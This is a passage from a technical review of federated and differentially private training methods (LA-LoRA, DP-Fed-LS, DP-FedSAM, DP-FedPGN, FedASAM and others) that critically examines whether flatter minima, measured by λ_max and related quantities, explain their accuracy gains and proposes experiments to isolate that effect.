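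Alternation helps only a little under federation or privacy alone, but it helps a lot when the two are combined. Gradient coupling exists in all three rows, so it can't explain this difference without also explaining how clients' noisy or clipped updates combine. Heterogeneity matters too. LA-LoRA at ε = 3 reached 80.8% on Tiny ImageNet with a milder Dirichlet split of 0.6, almost 19 points more than with a split of 0.1.

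LA-LoRA's convergence theorem doesn't address this interaction, because it covers a problem with no clients and no noise. It also assumes gradients rescaled by the inverse of AAᵀ or BᵀB, while the algorithm's clients use plain gradients. The theorem guarantees that the loss falls, but it includes no measure of curvature.

The ε stated in the privacy guarantee applies only to outsiders. The server sees each client's update, so ε against the server is √(N/q) times as large, where N is the number of clients and q is the fraction taking part. With 8 clients and q = 0.5, an ε of 1 becomes 4. Liu and colleagues also set each clipping threshold to the median length of the gradients it applies to. That median depends on private data, so a strict privacy guarantee would have to account for it.

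### What the λ_max figures measure

Liu and colleagues report that LA-LoRA lowered λ_max on CIFAR-100 from 42.45 to 30.12 without privacy noise, and from 101.62 to 64.77 at ε = 1. On Tiny ImageNet, λ_max fell from 44.80 to 33.25 without privacy noise, and from 115.36 to 69.53 at ε = 1. An ablation in the appendix shows that the value of 64.77 came from alternation without the filter, and reports the filter's effect separately. All four rows of the ablation are for CIFAR-100 at ε = 1.

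| Method | λ_max | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DP-LoRA | 101.62 | 55.98% |
| DP-LoRA with the filter | 80.33 | 67.95% |
| Alternation without the filter | 64.77 | 69.87% |
| LA-LoRA (both) | 55.76 | 74.56% |

The filter alone cut λ_max by 21%, alternation alone by 36%, and the two together by 45%. Accuracy rose in the same order, so flatness may have improved accuracy, or better training may have reduced the curvature.

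The ablation also includes QQP, a paraphrase detection task, where λ_max fell only from 43.7 to 40.2. The accuracies listed with these values match the paper's results for training without privacy noise, so they may not describe noisy training.

A more basic difficulty is that Liu and colleagues computed λ_max for the entries of A and B. Doubling B and halving A changes this λ_max but not the model, as with any pair of weights that a network multiplies together. Noise can have a similar effect. Suppose the correction is b₁a₁ + b₂a₂, the loss is half the squared difference between this sum and 1, and training has reached b₁ = a₁ = 1 and b₂ = a₂ = 0. λ_max is the sum of the four squared factors, which is 2. If noise then moves a₂ to 3, the sum is still 1 because b₂ is zero, but λ_max rises to 11.

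Privacy noise makes A and B larger at random, and part of the increase from 42 to 102 could come from this growth. Filtering and alternating both limit the growth, and that alone might lower λ_max. The fall from 42.45 to 30.12 needs a different explanation, since those runs had no privacy noise. Power iteration on the full matrices W would resolve the question, because the Hessian with respect to W depends only on the product BA. In the small example, the curvature with respect to the sum is 1 both before and after the noise.

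### How the filter works

The filter replaces each entry of a noisy gradient with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours on each side. The weights are

[1, 4, 6, 4, 1] / 16

The filter combines neighbouring values along the input dimension for A and along the output dimension for B, keeping the r components separate. It leaves a constant stretch of gradient unchanged and spreads a single spike of 16 into 1, 4, 6, 4, 1.

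Independent noise partly cancels in the average. Its variance falls to the sum of the squared weights, (1 + 16 + 36 + 16 + 1)/256 = 70/256, or about 27%, and its standard deviation falls to 52%. The filter gives the same result as averaging adjacent pairs four times. Each averaging multiplies a wave of frequency ω by cos(ω/2), apart from a half-step shift, so the whole filter multiplies it by cos⁴(ω/2). Slow waves pass nearly unchanged, a wave that repeats every four entries keeps a quarter of its height, and a pattern that alternates between +1 and −1 disappears.

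Filtering does not weaken the privacy guarantee, whether or not it helps training. Differential privacy has a post-processing property, which means that no calculation on already private results can make them less private unless it uses the private data again. The filter works only on gradients that already have noise added, so it does not use the private data.

Filtering helps only if the true gradient is smoother than the noise. Let c₁ be the correlation between neighbouring entries of the true gradient and c₂ the correlation between entries two places apart. The filtered gradient then keeps this fraction of its component along the true gradient:

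(6 + 8c₁ + 2c₂) / 16

If neighbouring entries are unrelated, the fraction is 37.5%. The noise keeps 52% of its standard deviation, so the signal shrinks more than the noise and filtering makes the direction worse. If c₂ equals c₁², the filter improves the signal-to-noise ratio only when c₁ is above about 0.28.

The hidden units of a network have no natural order, although Liu and colleagues call the input and output dimensions meaningful feature axes. Swapping two units, along with their weights in the next layer, leaves the network's output unchanged but gives many weights new neighbours. Gradients might still be smooth along these axes for other reasons. For example, if most entries in a row have the same sign, neighbouring entries will usually match in sign whatever the order.

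### Did the filter help by reducing noise?

The accuracies at different privacy levels make this doubtful. On Tiny ImageNet, weakening the privacy from ε = 1 to ε = 3 let Liu and colleagues lower the noise multiplier σ from 0.283 to 0.098. If the clipping thresholds were similar, the noise variance fell to 12% of its original value, but DP-LoRA's accuracy rose only from 30.2% to 30.6%. The filter added 18 to 19 points, even though it leaves 27% of the variance.

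The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100, where the much lower σ added half a point and the filter added about 12. Something other than the amount of noise seems to have limited DP-LoRA in these runs. Clipping is one possible cause, since the non-private runs did not use it and reached over 80% on both datasets.

The filter may also help by reducing the step size. It shortens the gradient unless the gradient is perfectly smooth, so it acts partly like a lower learning rate. For the vision tasks, Liu and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.01, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.2, which leaves a fivefold gap between 0.02 and 0.1. If the filter roughly halves the steps at 0.1, the effective rate is about 0.05, which could work better than any of the rates they tried.

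The language tasks fit this explanation. The clients trained with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so making all gradients smaller has almost no effect. The filter added only 0.2 to 0.8 points to DP-LoRA on the four tasks. But differential privacy had also reduced accuracy very little on those tasks, so any filter had less to recover.

Two controls could separate these explanations. The first would shuffle the entries into a fixed random order, filter them and restore the original order. This removes as much noise as the original filter but destroys any smoothness that depends on the order. If accuracy stays the same, the order of the features doesn't matter. The second would replace the filter with multiplication by 0.52, which leaves the same amount of noise, or search the learning rates more finely. If either gives the same accuracy as the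 filter, smoothing adds nothing beyond smaller steps. If the shuffled filter works and smaller steps don't, the benefit must come from something like a shared sign.

There is already a comparison with a filter that needs no natural order. Doppler, an earlier method for private training, smooths each weight's gradient over successive steps:

new output = (9/11) · previous output + (current gradient + previous gradient)/11

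Doppler, added to DP-LoRA at ε = 3, reached 66.1% on CIFAR-100 and 48.5% on Tiny ImageNet, while the filter across neighbours reached 69.1% and 49.9%. Most of the gain therefore didn't require any assumption about neighbouring weights. Doppler cuts the noise variance in a single step to 1/11 of its original value, but it spreads the noise over later steps instead of removing it, so over a long run the total noise in the weights is almost the same as without Doppler.

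The strength of LA-LoRA's filter is uncertain. The fixed kernel has no adjustable parameter, yet the experiments vary a smoothing parameter σ_s from 0 to 0.05. On Tiny ImageNet at ε = 1, accuracy rose from 54.1% at σ_s = 0 to 60.7% at σ_s = 0.01, the same accuracy as with the fixed kernel. No formula relates σ_s to the kernel. If σ_s were the width of a Gaussian kernel measured in entries, a value of 0.05 would give each neighbour a weight of about e^(−200) and the filter would do nothing, whereas the fixed kernel has a width of 1 by that measure.

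The filter's exact width made little difference to accuracy. Kernels of three, five and seven entries leave 37.5%, 27.3% and 22.6% of the noise variance, but the resulting accuracies were within a point of one another.

### Laplacian smoothing of the average

The idea of smoothing across neighbouring weights was already in Liang, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Laplacian Smoothing*. Their method, DP-Fed-LS, protects whole clients and filters once per round, on the server, after averaging the clipped updates and adding noise. The server arranges the entries of the noisy average v in a ring and finds the smoothed update u from

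uᵢ + σ_ls · (2uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁ − uᵢ₊₁) = vᵢ

In matrix form this is (I + σ_ls·L)u = v, where the first row of the matrix is (1 + 2σ_ls, −σ_ls, 0, …, 0, −σ_ls) and each later row is the row above shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. With four weights, σ_ls = 1 and a single spike v = (1, 0, 0, 0), the solution is about (0.47, 0.20, 0.13, 0.20). For millions of weights, a fast Fourier transform solves the system efficiently.

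The smoothed update minimises ‖u − v‖² plus σ_ls times the sum of squared differences between neighbours. Liang and colleagues split its expected squared error into two parts:

Σᵢ (σ_ls·ℓᵢ / (1 + σ_ls·ℓᵢ))² · aᵢ² + ν² · Σᵢ 1/(1 + σ_ls·ℓᵢ)²

Here ν² is the noise variance, aᵢ is the true update's component in the i-th wave pattern, and ℓᵢ is larger for faster waves. The first sum is the error from blurring the true update, and the second is the remaining noise. More smoothing increases the blurring error and reduces the noise, so it helps only if the true update has small components in the fast waves.

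Liang and colleagues checked this condition directly, which the LA-LoRA paper did not. They took averaged updates from training without privacy noise and plotted their wave components for the first convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer. In rounds 1 to 200, the high-frequency components fell with frequency roughly as a power law. But these layers are favourable cases, because neighbouring weights in a convolutional filter usually correspond to neighbouring pixels, and the inputs to a first fully connected layer usually come from positions in an image. The hidden dimensions of a transformer have no such layout.

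With the same privacy guarantee, DP-Fed-LS improved the accuracy of a logistic regression on handwritten digits, a convolutional network on photographed house numbers, and a text model trained on Shakespeare. Only the Shakespeare clients had heterogeneous data.

At σ_ls = 1, Laplacian smoothing leaves about 27% of the noise variance, almost the same as LA-LoRA's kernel. Later work has used much weaker smoothing. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *DP-FedPGN*, added it to DP-FedAvg and, with σ_ls = 0.01, to their own method. These are ResNet-18 accuracies without and with smoothing:

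| Dataset | Method | ε = 8 | No privacy noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | DP-FedAvg | 42.4% → 42.8% | 80.9% → 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | DP-FedPGN | 53.3% → 60.1% | 85.1% → 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | DP-FedAvg | 13.5% → 13.8% | 45.1% → 47.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | DP-FedPGN | 19.0% → 22.2% | 54.1% → 59.7% |

In three of the four rows, smoothing helped more without privacy noise than with it. At σ_ls = 0.01, smoothing removes only 4% of the noise variance and weakens each wave by at most 4%. It is hard to see how such a small change could add 5.6 points on CIFAR-100 when there is no privacy noise to remove. The paper's loss plots look flatter with smoothing, but it doesn't report λ_max for them.

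### SAM under privacy noise

Another approach is to keep the noise but train a model that tolerates it better. In DP-FedSAM, Shi and colleagues have each client train with SAM before clipping its update and adding noise. They expected a flatter model to lose less accuracy when noise moves its weights. They also expected clipping to remove less of each update, and it does, because SAM's updates turned out to be shorter.

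Shortening updates helps only until their length reaches the threshold C. The noise depends on C, not on the length of the update, so shrinking an update below C reduces the signal and leaves the noise the same.

With 500 clients on CIFAR-10 and a Dirichlet α of 0.6, DP-FedSAM was more accurate than DP-FedAvg at every privacy level:

| ε | DP-FedAvg | DP-FedSAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 38.2% | 39.9% |
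| 6 | 43.9% | 47.9% |
| 8 | 46.7% | 51.3% |
| 10 | 49.1% | 53.2% |

The gain was smallest at ε = 4, where the privacy was strongest. If SAM helped mainly by making the model tolerate noise, one might expect the gain to be largest there.

Shi and colleagues also report a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. On handwritten characters it fell from 17.4 to 10.8 points. About two thirds of that drop came from lower training accuracy, and the rest from a 2.1-point rise in test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, DP-FedAvg scored 92% on training data and 16% on test data, a gap of 76 points. A global model trained under so much noise is unlikely to have memorised the training set, so the training figure probably describes client models after 30 passes over their own hundred images. In that case, the gap compares two different models.

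They state in one theorem that SAM makes a client's update less sensitive to a change in the client's data, and they infer better privacy from it. The bound can't be right as stated, because it is proportional to ρ². At ρ = 0, where SAM becomes ordinary training, it implies that changing the data never changes the update. In any case, the privacy guarantee comes from C and σ, which are the same with or without SAM.

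The later DP-FedPGN experiments contradict the accuracy gains. They also used 500 clients and ResNet-18, but DP-FedSAM scored below DP-FedAvg on CIFAR-10, by 8.6 points at α = 0.1 and 9.4 points at α = 0.6. Clients made 5 local passes instead of the original 30, and the clipping threshold followed the median update length instead of staying at 0.2. Longer local training produces longer updates, so clipping probably did more damage in the original experiments, which gave SAM's shorter updates a larger advantage. No experiment has tested this explanation.

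### Penalising the global gradient

DP-FedPGN aims at the global loss instead of each client's own. Liu and colleagues add a penalty on the length of the global gradient:

F(w) + λ‖∇F(w)‖

The slope of this penalty involves the Hessian, which they approximate with two gradients, one at w and one a distance ρ uphill. With β = λ/ρ, the combined direction is

(1 − β)·∇F(w) + β·∇F(w + ρ∇F/‖∇F‖)

At β = 1 this is SAM. As in FedGloSS, the previous round's pseudo-gradient g replaces ∇F, here both as the uphill direction and as the first term. Each local step then follows

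(1 − β)·g + β·∇Fᵢ(wᵢ + ρ·g/‖g‖)

and needs one new gradient instead of SAM's two. The experiments set β to 0.3 and ρ to 0.2.

The gradient is zero at both sharp and flat minima, so the penalty favours flat ones only when noise keeps the model away from the minimum. At a given distance from the minimum, the gradient grows in proportion to the curvature, so the penalty is larger around sharper minima.

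The momentum term g is already private because it comes from earlier noisy updates. Each client therefore subtracts the part of its update due to g, clips only the rest, and puts g's part back after adding the noise. With β = 0.3, the part to be clipped contains the new gradients at 30% of their full size. This scaling partly explains the shorter updates that Liu and colleagues observe before clipping, so those updates don't show that the model is flatter.

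Momentum is also a filter over time, much like Doppler. If the clipping threshold shrinks along with the updates, each round's direction is 30% new noisy gradient (β = 0.3) and 70% old direction. The noise variance in that direction settles at β/(2 − β), or about 18%, of what it would be without momentum. Testing a version with the same momentum but ρ = 0, which removes the uphill step, would show how much that step adds to this filtering.

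With ResNet-18, DP-FedPGN reached 53.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, compared with 38.7% for DP-FedAvg, and 22.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 14.9%. Without privacy noise, it still beat DP-FedAvg by 4.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.0 points on CIFAR-100. Much of its advantage on CIFAR-100 therefore doesn't depend on tolerating that noise.

Its convergence theorem assumes that every client's update is shorter than the clipping threshold, so clipping never changes an update. In the experiments, the threshold was the median update length, so about half of the updates were clipped.

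## Is flatness the reason these methods generalise better?

Methods that flatten the global model usually make it more accurate, but the federated experiments do not show that flatness causes the gain. The same methods also lower the training loss, reduce client drift or change the step length, and any of these could raise accuracy. Existing theoretical bounds are also too loose to explain why one trained model generalises better than another.

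### Known clients and unseen clients

A global model can do badly on a new client for three reasons, which add up:

loss on unseen clients = training loss + generalisation gap + participation gap

The generalisation gap here is the rise in loss from the training data to new data from the same clients. The participation gap is the further rise in loss on clients that never took part in training. The classic argument for flat minima concerns only the generalisation gap.

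The two gaps depend on different sample sizes. With 100 clients holding 500 images each, there are 50,000 images but only 100 clients. If a fixed model's loss varies between clients with a standard deviation of 0.5, its average over 100 clients has a standard error of 0.05, however many images each client holds. Sun and Tao point out that a model can do well on new data from its training clients and still have a large error on data from other clients.

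The usual CIFAR experiments test only known clients, because every client eventually takes part in training and the test images come from the same overall mix. Caldarola and colleagues also trained on landmark photographs from 1,262 clients and tested on pictures by other photographers. FedAvg reached 61.9% accuracy, FedSAM 63.7% and FedASAM 64.2%, while averaging FedAvg's models over rounds gave 66.1%. In a street-scene experiment, each client had images from one city and the test images came from other cities. The overlap between predicted and true regions was 38.7% with FedAvg, 41.2% with FedSAM and 42.3% with FedASAM. The methods therefore help on unseen clients too, but without accuracies on new data from the training clients, we can't tell which of the two gaps shrank or whether the models simply trained better.

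### The PAC-Bayes bound behind SAM

Foret and colleagues derived SAM's bound from PAC-Bayes theory, which gives guarantees for a random cloud of models. Before seeing the data, one fixes a distribution P over the weights, called the prior. After training, one chooses a second distribution Q, such as a bell-shaped cloud around the trained weights w. If the n training examples are independent and the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

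(average loss of Q on new data) ≤ (average training loss of Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) )

where KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P.

Suppose both clouds have standard deviation σ in every weight and P is centred on zero. Then KL(Q‖P) is ‖w‖²/(2σ²), so a wider cloud makes the square root smaller. But it also raises the training loss, by about ½σ² times the Hessian trace near a minimum. A flat model can afford a wider cloud. With the best σ, and without the small logarithmic term, the two costs add up to about

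0.94 · (trace · ‖w‖² / n)^(1/3)

For a trace of 4,000, weights of length 10 and 50,000 examples, this is about 1.9, which is no guarantee at all for a loss that can't exceed 1. Cutting the trace to an eighth would halve it. (Strictly, one must fix σ in advance, but a small extra term pays for trying several values.)

This version of the bound contains the trace and the norm of the weights, ‖w‖, but not λ_max. Centring the prior on the initial weights replaces ‖w‖ with the distance travelled from them, so shorter steps can tighten the bound without any change in curvature.

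Foret and colleagues replace the average over the cloud with the worst loss within distance ρ. For a model with k weights they get

L_new(w) ≤ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L_train(w + ε) + √( (k·log(1 + (‖w‖²/ρ²)·(1 + √(log(n)/k))²) + 4·log(n/δ) + Õ(1)) / (n − 1) )

where Õ(1) stands for terms that grow very slowly. The bound also assumes that random noise of this size does not lower the model's average loss on new data.

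Using the worst case makes the bound much looser. At a minimum of the loss, random noise of length ρ raises the loss by about ½ρ² times the average eigenvalue, while the worst change of the same length raises it by about ½ρ²·λ_max. With 1.66 million weights, a trace of 4,000 and a λ_max of 100, the worst rise is about 41,500 times the average one.

With ρ = 0.05 and the same example, the square root is about 19. FedASAM's λ_max was 30.1, compared with 93.5 for FedAvg, and that difference would reduce the other term by only 0.08. The bound gives a reason to try SAM, but it can't account for a gain of a few points in accuracy.

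### The federated bounds

The federated bounds use the size of the layers instead of the curvature of the loss. They also use margins. An example's margin is the amount by which the score of its correct class exceeds the highest other score. For a network with weight matrices Wⱼ, let

V = (Πⱼ ‖Wⱼ‖²) · Σⱼ (‖Wⱼ‖_F² / ‖Wⱼ‖²)

Here ‖Wⱼ‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which layer j can stretch an input, and ‖Wⱼ‖_F² is the sum of the layer's squared weights.

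Sun and Tao restate the bound for FedSMOO. With high probability, the perturbed global model's error rate on new data is at most

(share of training examples with a margin of γ or less) + O( √( (D²R²h·log(hD)·V + log(DNn/δ)) / (γ²(Nn − 1)) ) )

for D layers of at most h units, inputs of length at most R, and N clients with n examples each. The network must have no biases, and its activation functions must map zero to zero and never change faster than their input.

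FedSAM's bound, from Qu and colleagues, has much the same terms, but divides by n where the FedSMOO bound divides by Nn − 1. With 100 clients and 500 images each, the sample size in the bound is 500 instead of 50,000, so the guarantee doesn't improve when more clients join. The published formula also lacks the square root, which is probably an oversight. The proof requires SAM's perturbation to change the network's outputs by at most γ/8.

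FedSAM's bound also perturbs the model separately for each client, so with N clients it describes N different models. Sun and Tao note that averaging these models' margins does not give the margin of the single global model that the server deploys.

A low λ_max is not enough for either bound, because it determines neither V nor the margins. An extreme example is a network with at least three layers, no biases and all weights equal to zero. Its scores are zero for every image, and a small weight change of length r alters them by at most a constant times r³, so the gradient, the Hessian and λ_max are all zero. The loss is the same on training and new data, so the generalisation gap is also zero. But the network gives each of 100 classes a probability of 1%, and no training example has a positive margin.

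### Evidence from centralised training

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) supplied the strongest evidence for a link between flatness and generalisation. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different batch sizes, learning rates, depths and other settings, stopped them all at the same training loss, and compared over 40 measures with the generalisation gap. Measures based on sharpness were among the best predictors. Many measures based on layer norms, like V, did poorly, and some correlated with the gap in the wrong direction, so the quantity in the federated bounds has a worse record than the sharpness it replaces.

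The study varied training settings, and sharpness changed along with them. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* comes closer to testing cause and effect, because it examines methods known to lower λ_max. Larger learning rates and SAM both lowered λ_max at every batch size, but they stopped improving generalisation when batches were large. Very heavy dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, lowered λ_max and made generalisation worse. Batch normalisation improved generalisation without consistently lowering λ_max. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that lowering λ_max itself improves generalisation.

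λ_max might simply be the wrong measure. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore used adaptive sharpness, which removes the effect of rescaling. They found a clear positive correlation with the generalisation gap in restricted settings, such as residual networks on CIFAR-10 trained with one particular combination of data augmentations. It disappeared when they compared all the models jointly, and for vision transformers it was much weaker even within such groups. Sharpness often followed the learning rate, which can help or harm generalisation depending on the task. They advise against blanket statements that flatter minima generalise better, even as claims about correlation.

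Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied small two-layer networks in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, and found that the answer depends on the architecture:

- Without biases, every flattest solution generalises.
- With biases, some of the flattest solutions merely memorise the training data, and SAM fails to generalise.
- With a form of layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs, such memorising solutions also exist, but SAM generalises anyway.

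In the last case, equally flat solutions generalise badly, so flatness can't be the whole explanation for SAM's success. Something about the path SAM takes during training must matter too.

The amount of data also affects which minima training finds. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) measured the volume of minima in weight space and found sharp minima that generalise well. Training rarely finds them because their volumes are small, but their relative volume grows with more data. A federated client usually has little data, so a minimum that suits all clients could look sharp on that client's local loss.

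### Eigenvalues and accuracy in federated experiments

Caldarola and colleagues report the best-known measurements of λ_max alongside accuracy, for CIFAR-100 with one class per client (α = 0). The table gives accuracy at two levels of client participation because participation strongly affects accuracy in this setting.

| Method | λ_max | Accuracy, 5 clients per round | Accuracy, 20 clients per round |
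| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 93.5 | 30.3% | 38.6% |
| FedSAM | 70.3 | 31.0% | 38.6% |
| FedASAM | 30.1 | 36.0% | 40.8% |
| FedASAM with averaging over rounds | 24.6 | 42.0% | 41.6% |
| FedAvg with averaging over rounds | above 93.5 | 39.3% | 39.9% |
| FedSAM with averaging over rounds | above 70.3 | 39.3% | 39.2% |

In the first four rows, λ_max falls as accuracy rises, at least with 5 clients per round. But the size of the fall is a poor guide to the size of the gain. From FedAvg to FedSAM, λ_max drops by 23 and accuracy rises by 0.8 points, while adding averaging to FedASAM lowers λ_max by less than 6 and raises accuracy by 6 points. If the λ_max values come from runs with 20 clients per round, the fourfold drop across the four rows goes with a gain of only three points.

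The last two rows contradict the pattern. Averaging alone raised FedAvg's λ_max, yet it also raised accuracy by nine points, more than FedASAM did. Caldarola and colleagues reply that averaging lowered the ratio λ_max/λ₅, which they take as a sign that most of the spectrum lies in a region of lower curvature. They add that the method with the best λ_max also had the best ratio. But averaging must also have raised λ₅, as explained earlier, so the lower ratio doesn't support flatness as the explanation. A lower trace might support it, because the remaining eigenvalues could still have fallen.

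Lee and Yoon measured λ_max for six methods on CIFAR-100, at the lowest and highest levels of heterogeneity. The accuracies are for 5 clients per round.

| Method | λ_max, one class per client | Accuracy | λ_max, nearly homogeneous | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 81.6 | 29.4% | 103.2 | 50.4% |
| FedSAM | 43.3 | 29.4% | 25.4 | 54.1% |
| FedASAM | 25.5 | 34.4% | 15.0 | 54.6% |
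| MoFedSAM | 15.1 | 29.0% | 27.3 | 52.1% |
| FedSMOO | 25.8 | 35.4% | 23.4 | 54.3% |
| FedGF | 14.1 | 45.4% | 23.5 | 54.2% |

Six methods form 15 pairs. The flatter model is more accurate in all 15 pairs when the data are nearly homogeneous, and in 10 of them when each client has only one class. These counts may not be enough to conclude that flatness predicts accuracy well until heterogeneity interferes.

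However, most of these λ_max values may belong to CIFAR-10 because of the probable copying error mentioned earlier. Compared with the CIFAR-10 accuracies, they order 9 of 15 pairs correctly on nearly homogeneous data and 14 of 15 with one class per client, which reverses the pattern. Whichever dataset they belong to, the values support a general association between flatness and accuracy across methods, but not a claim about how that association changes with heterogeneity.

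Comparing models across the two data splits can also mislead, because a strong effect of the training conditions can hide or reverse a pattern within each group. FedAvg on homogeneous data has the highest λ_max in the table, 103, yet its accuracy is 50.4%, compared with 45.4% for FedGF with one class per client, which has the lowest λ_max, 14. Andriushchenko and colleagues' joint comparisons have the same difficulty.

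The most informative comparison is between MoFedSAM and FedGF with one class per client. Their λ_max values are almost equal, but FedGF's accuracy is 16 points higher. Lee and Yoon also measure the average loss after adding random noise to the weights, which is 2.64 for MoFedSAM and 1.36 for FedGF. They list this as a flatness measure, but it is a total loss rather than a rise in loss, so a model with a high loss scores badly even if the loss around it is flat. In their loss plots, the lowest loss is 2.71 for FedSAM's global model and 1.65 for FedGF's. Curvature is therefore not needed to explain FedGF's lead, because its model fits the global loss much better.

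In their paper on FedSMOO, Sun and Tao report a λ_max of 177.18 with FedSAM and 107.44 with FedSMOO on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, a drop of 39%. The distance between the client models and their average also fell, from 1.245 to 1.061. FedSMOO limits client drift as well as aligning the perturbations, so the lower λ_max could be a by-product of clients staying closer together.

The other comparison is between FedSMOO and MoFedSAM on CIFAR-100. FedSMOO was 1.63 points more accurate at α = 0.1 (46.48% against 44.85%) but 0.46 points less accurate at α = 0.6 (53.92% against 54.38%). Both differences are larger than the reported spread over five runs, which was at most 0.25 points. A shared perturbation therefore doesn't guarantee better accuracy. Without λ_max for these models, though, we can't tell whether the flatter model was less accurate in either setting.

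Caldarola and colleagues report that FedGloSS consistently reached flatter minima and better accuracy than earlier methods. Their measurements also include the exception mentioned earlier, in which FedSMOO's perturbation correction was accompanied by both higher accuracy and a higher λ_max.

### Did the generalisation gap shrink?

If flatness narrows the generalisation gap, test accuracy should rise relative to training accuracy. Qu and colleagues published both accuracies but did not compare the gaps. Each cell gives training accuracy, test accuracy and the difference between them in percentage points.

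| Data | FedAvg | FedSAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten characters, α = 0.6 | 95.1%, 84.4%, 10.7 | 95.7%, 84.8%, 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100, α = 0.6 | 79.6%, 53.6%, 26.0 | 81.0%, 54.7%, 26.4 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.3 | 91.9%, 77.4%, 14.5 | 92.9%, 79.8%, 13.1 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.6 | 93.2%, 81.9%, 11.3 | 94.2%, 83.1%, 11.1 |
| CIFAR-10, homogeneous | 95.0%, 86.0%, 9.0 | 95.4%, 87.4%, 8.1 |

FedSAM raised training accuracy in every row. On CIFAR-100, training accuracy rose by 1.5 points and test accuracy by 1.1, so the gap between them widened slightly. The gap narrowed noticeably only on CIFAR-10, by 0.9 points with homogeneous data and by 1.4 points at α = 0.3. In the other rows, the higher training accuracy is enough to explain the higher test accuracy.

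MoFedSAM is one exception. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.3, its gap was 10.8 points, compared with 12.5 for FedCM, which uses the same momentum without SAM. Both had a training accuracy of about 94%, so SAM seems to have helped on new data there. On CIFAR-100, however, their gaps were almost the same, at 26.0 and 26.6 points.

FedSAM also made accuracy more even across known clients. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviation of test accuracy between clients was 5.4 points with FedAvg and 4.4 with FedSAM. This could matter more to a client with low accuracy than a one-point gain in average accuracy, but it doesn't show that flatness caused the improvement.

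### Other explanations for the gains

Lower training loss is the most serious alternative explanation to flatness. When each client holds only one class, global models are still far from fitting their training data, so their low test accuracy is largely due to underfitting. Comparing λ_max between such models confuses flatness with training progress. Better training can also lower λ_max and raise accuracy together, because confident correct predictions reduce the curvature of cross-entropy.

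When two models have the same training accuracy, something other than flatness could still explain a difference in their test accuracy. Sun and Tao describe another experiment comparing two methods that don't take sharpness-aware steps. When clients trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight, the global model reached 98% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 575 rounds. With FedLADA, which mixes each client's adaptive direction with a shared one, it took 765 rounds to reach the same training accuracy, but only FedLADA reached 84% test accuracy.

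Statistically adjusting for the clients' final distance from the global model would not rule out client drift as the explanation for better generalisation. FedInit starts each client's local training at w + β(w − hᵢ), where w is the global model and hᵢ is the client's own last model. On CIFAR-10 with β = 0, the final distance was 0.855 and accuracy was 72.5%. With β = 0.10, the distance fell to 0.760 and accuracy rose to 76.0%. With β = −0.10, the distance also fell, to 0.815, but accuracy dropped to 67.5%. Because a smaller final distance can accompany higher or lower accuracy, an experiment has to control drift during training.

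Smaller steps can raise accuracy too. In the FedSWA experiments, decaying the learning rate during local training raised accuracy by 5.6 points, without any term targeting curvature. Methods that shorten the client's updates may benefit in the same way. The learning rate also directly affects λ_max, so a comparison of two methods should include FedAvg with several learning rates and schedules.

Rescaling the weights can change λ_max without changing any prediction, so differences in weight size may account for part of any measured gap in λ_max. Other regularisers also complicate the comparison. Caldarola and colleagues also trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. The results on nearly homogeneous CIFAR-100 data with 5 clients per round were as follows.

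| Method | Without mixup | With mixup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 49.9% | 55.3% |
| FedSAM | 54.0% | 54.2% |
| FedASAM | 54.8% | 49.8% |

On homogeneous data, FedASAM was five points ahead of FedAvg without mixup and nearly six points behind with it. (The paper says mixup made every algorithm worse, but its figures for FedAvg contradict this.) One explanation is that mixup and SAM both reduce overfitting, so a small network trained with both can no longer fit the data well enough. With one class per client, overfitting to the whole training set is less of a problem, and FedASAM still led by about four points with mixup. Its gain there may have a different cause from its gain on homogeneous data.

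### An experiment that would isolate flatness

An experiment would have to change the curvature of the global loss and leave the other candidates alone. In a simulation the experimenter has all the clients' data, so this is possible:

1. Train FedAvg and FedASAM with the same clients in each round, at α = 0 and α = 1000, and save the final global models.
2. Continue training each model on the pooled data, which removes client drift. Minimise f + μ·trace(H), where f is the global loss, with several values of μ. A positive μ flattens the model, a negative one sharpens it, and μ = 0 is the control.
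3. Use the same learning rate and batch size in every run, and hold the length of each layer's weights fixed, so that changing the scale of a layer can't change its curvature.
4. Stop every run at the same training loss, chosen so that all of them can reach it quickly.
5. Measure test loss and accuracy, together with λ_max, the trace and adaptive sharpness on the pooled training data. Do this for new data from the training clients and separately for clients held out from the start.

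If flatness causes better generalisation, test loss should fall steadily as μ rises, and flattening FedAvg's model should close much of its gap to FedASAM. If the trace changes several-fold but test loss stays the same, flatness by this measure is not the cause. The μ = 0 runs would also show how much of FedASAM's original lead remains once both models fit the training data equally well. At α = 0, that lead could largely disappear.

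The number of runs needed depends on how much accuracy varies by chance from run to run. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, ten runs per condition give the difference between two conditions' means a standard error of about 0.7 points. That is small enough to detect an effect of two points, but not one of half a point.

A cheaper test would stay within federated training and reverse SAM's first step. For a client with gradient g, SAM uses approximately

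g + ρ·Hg/‖g‖

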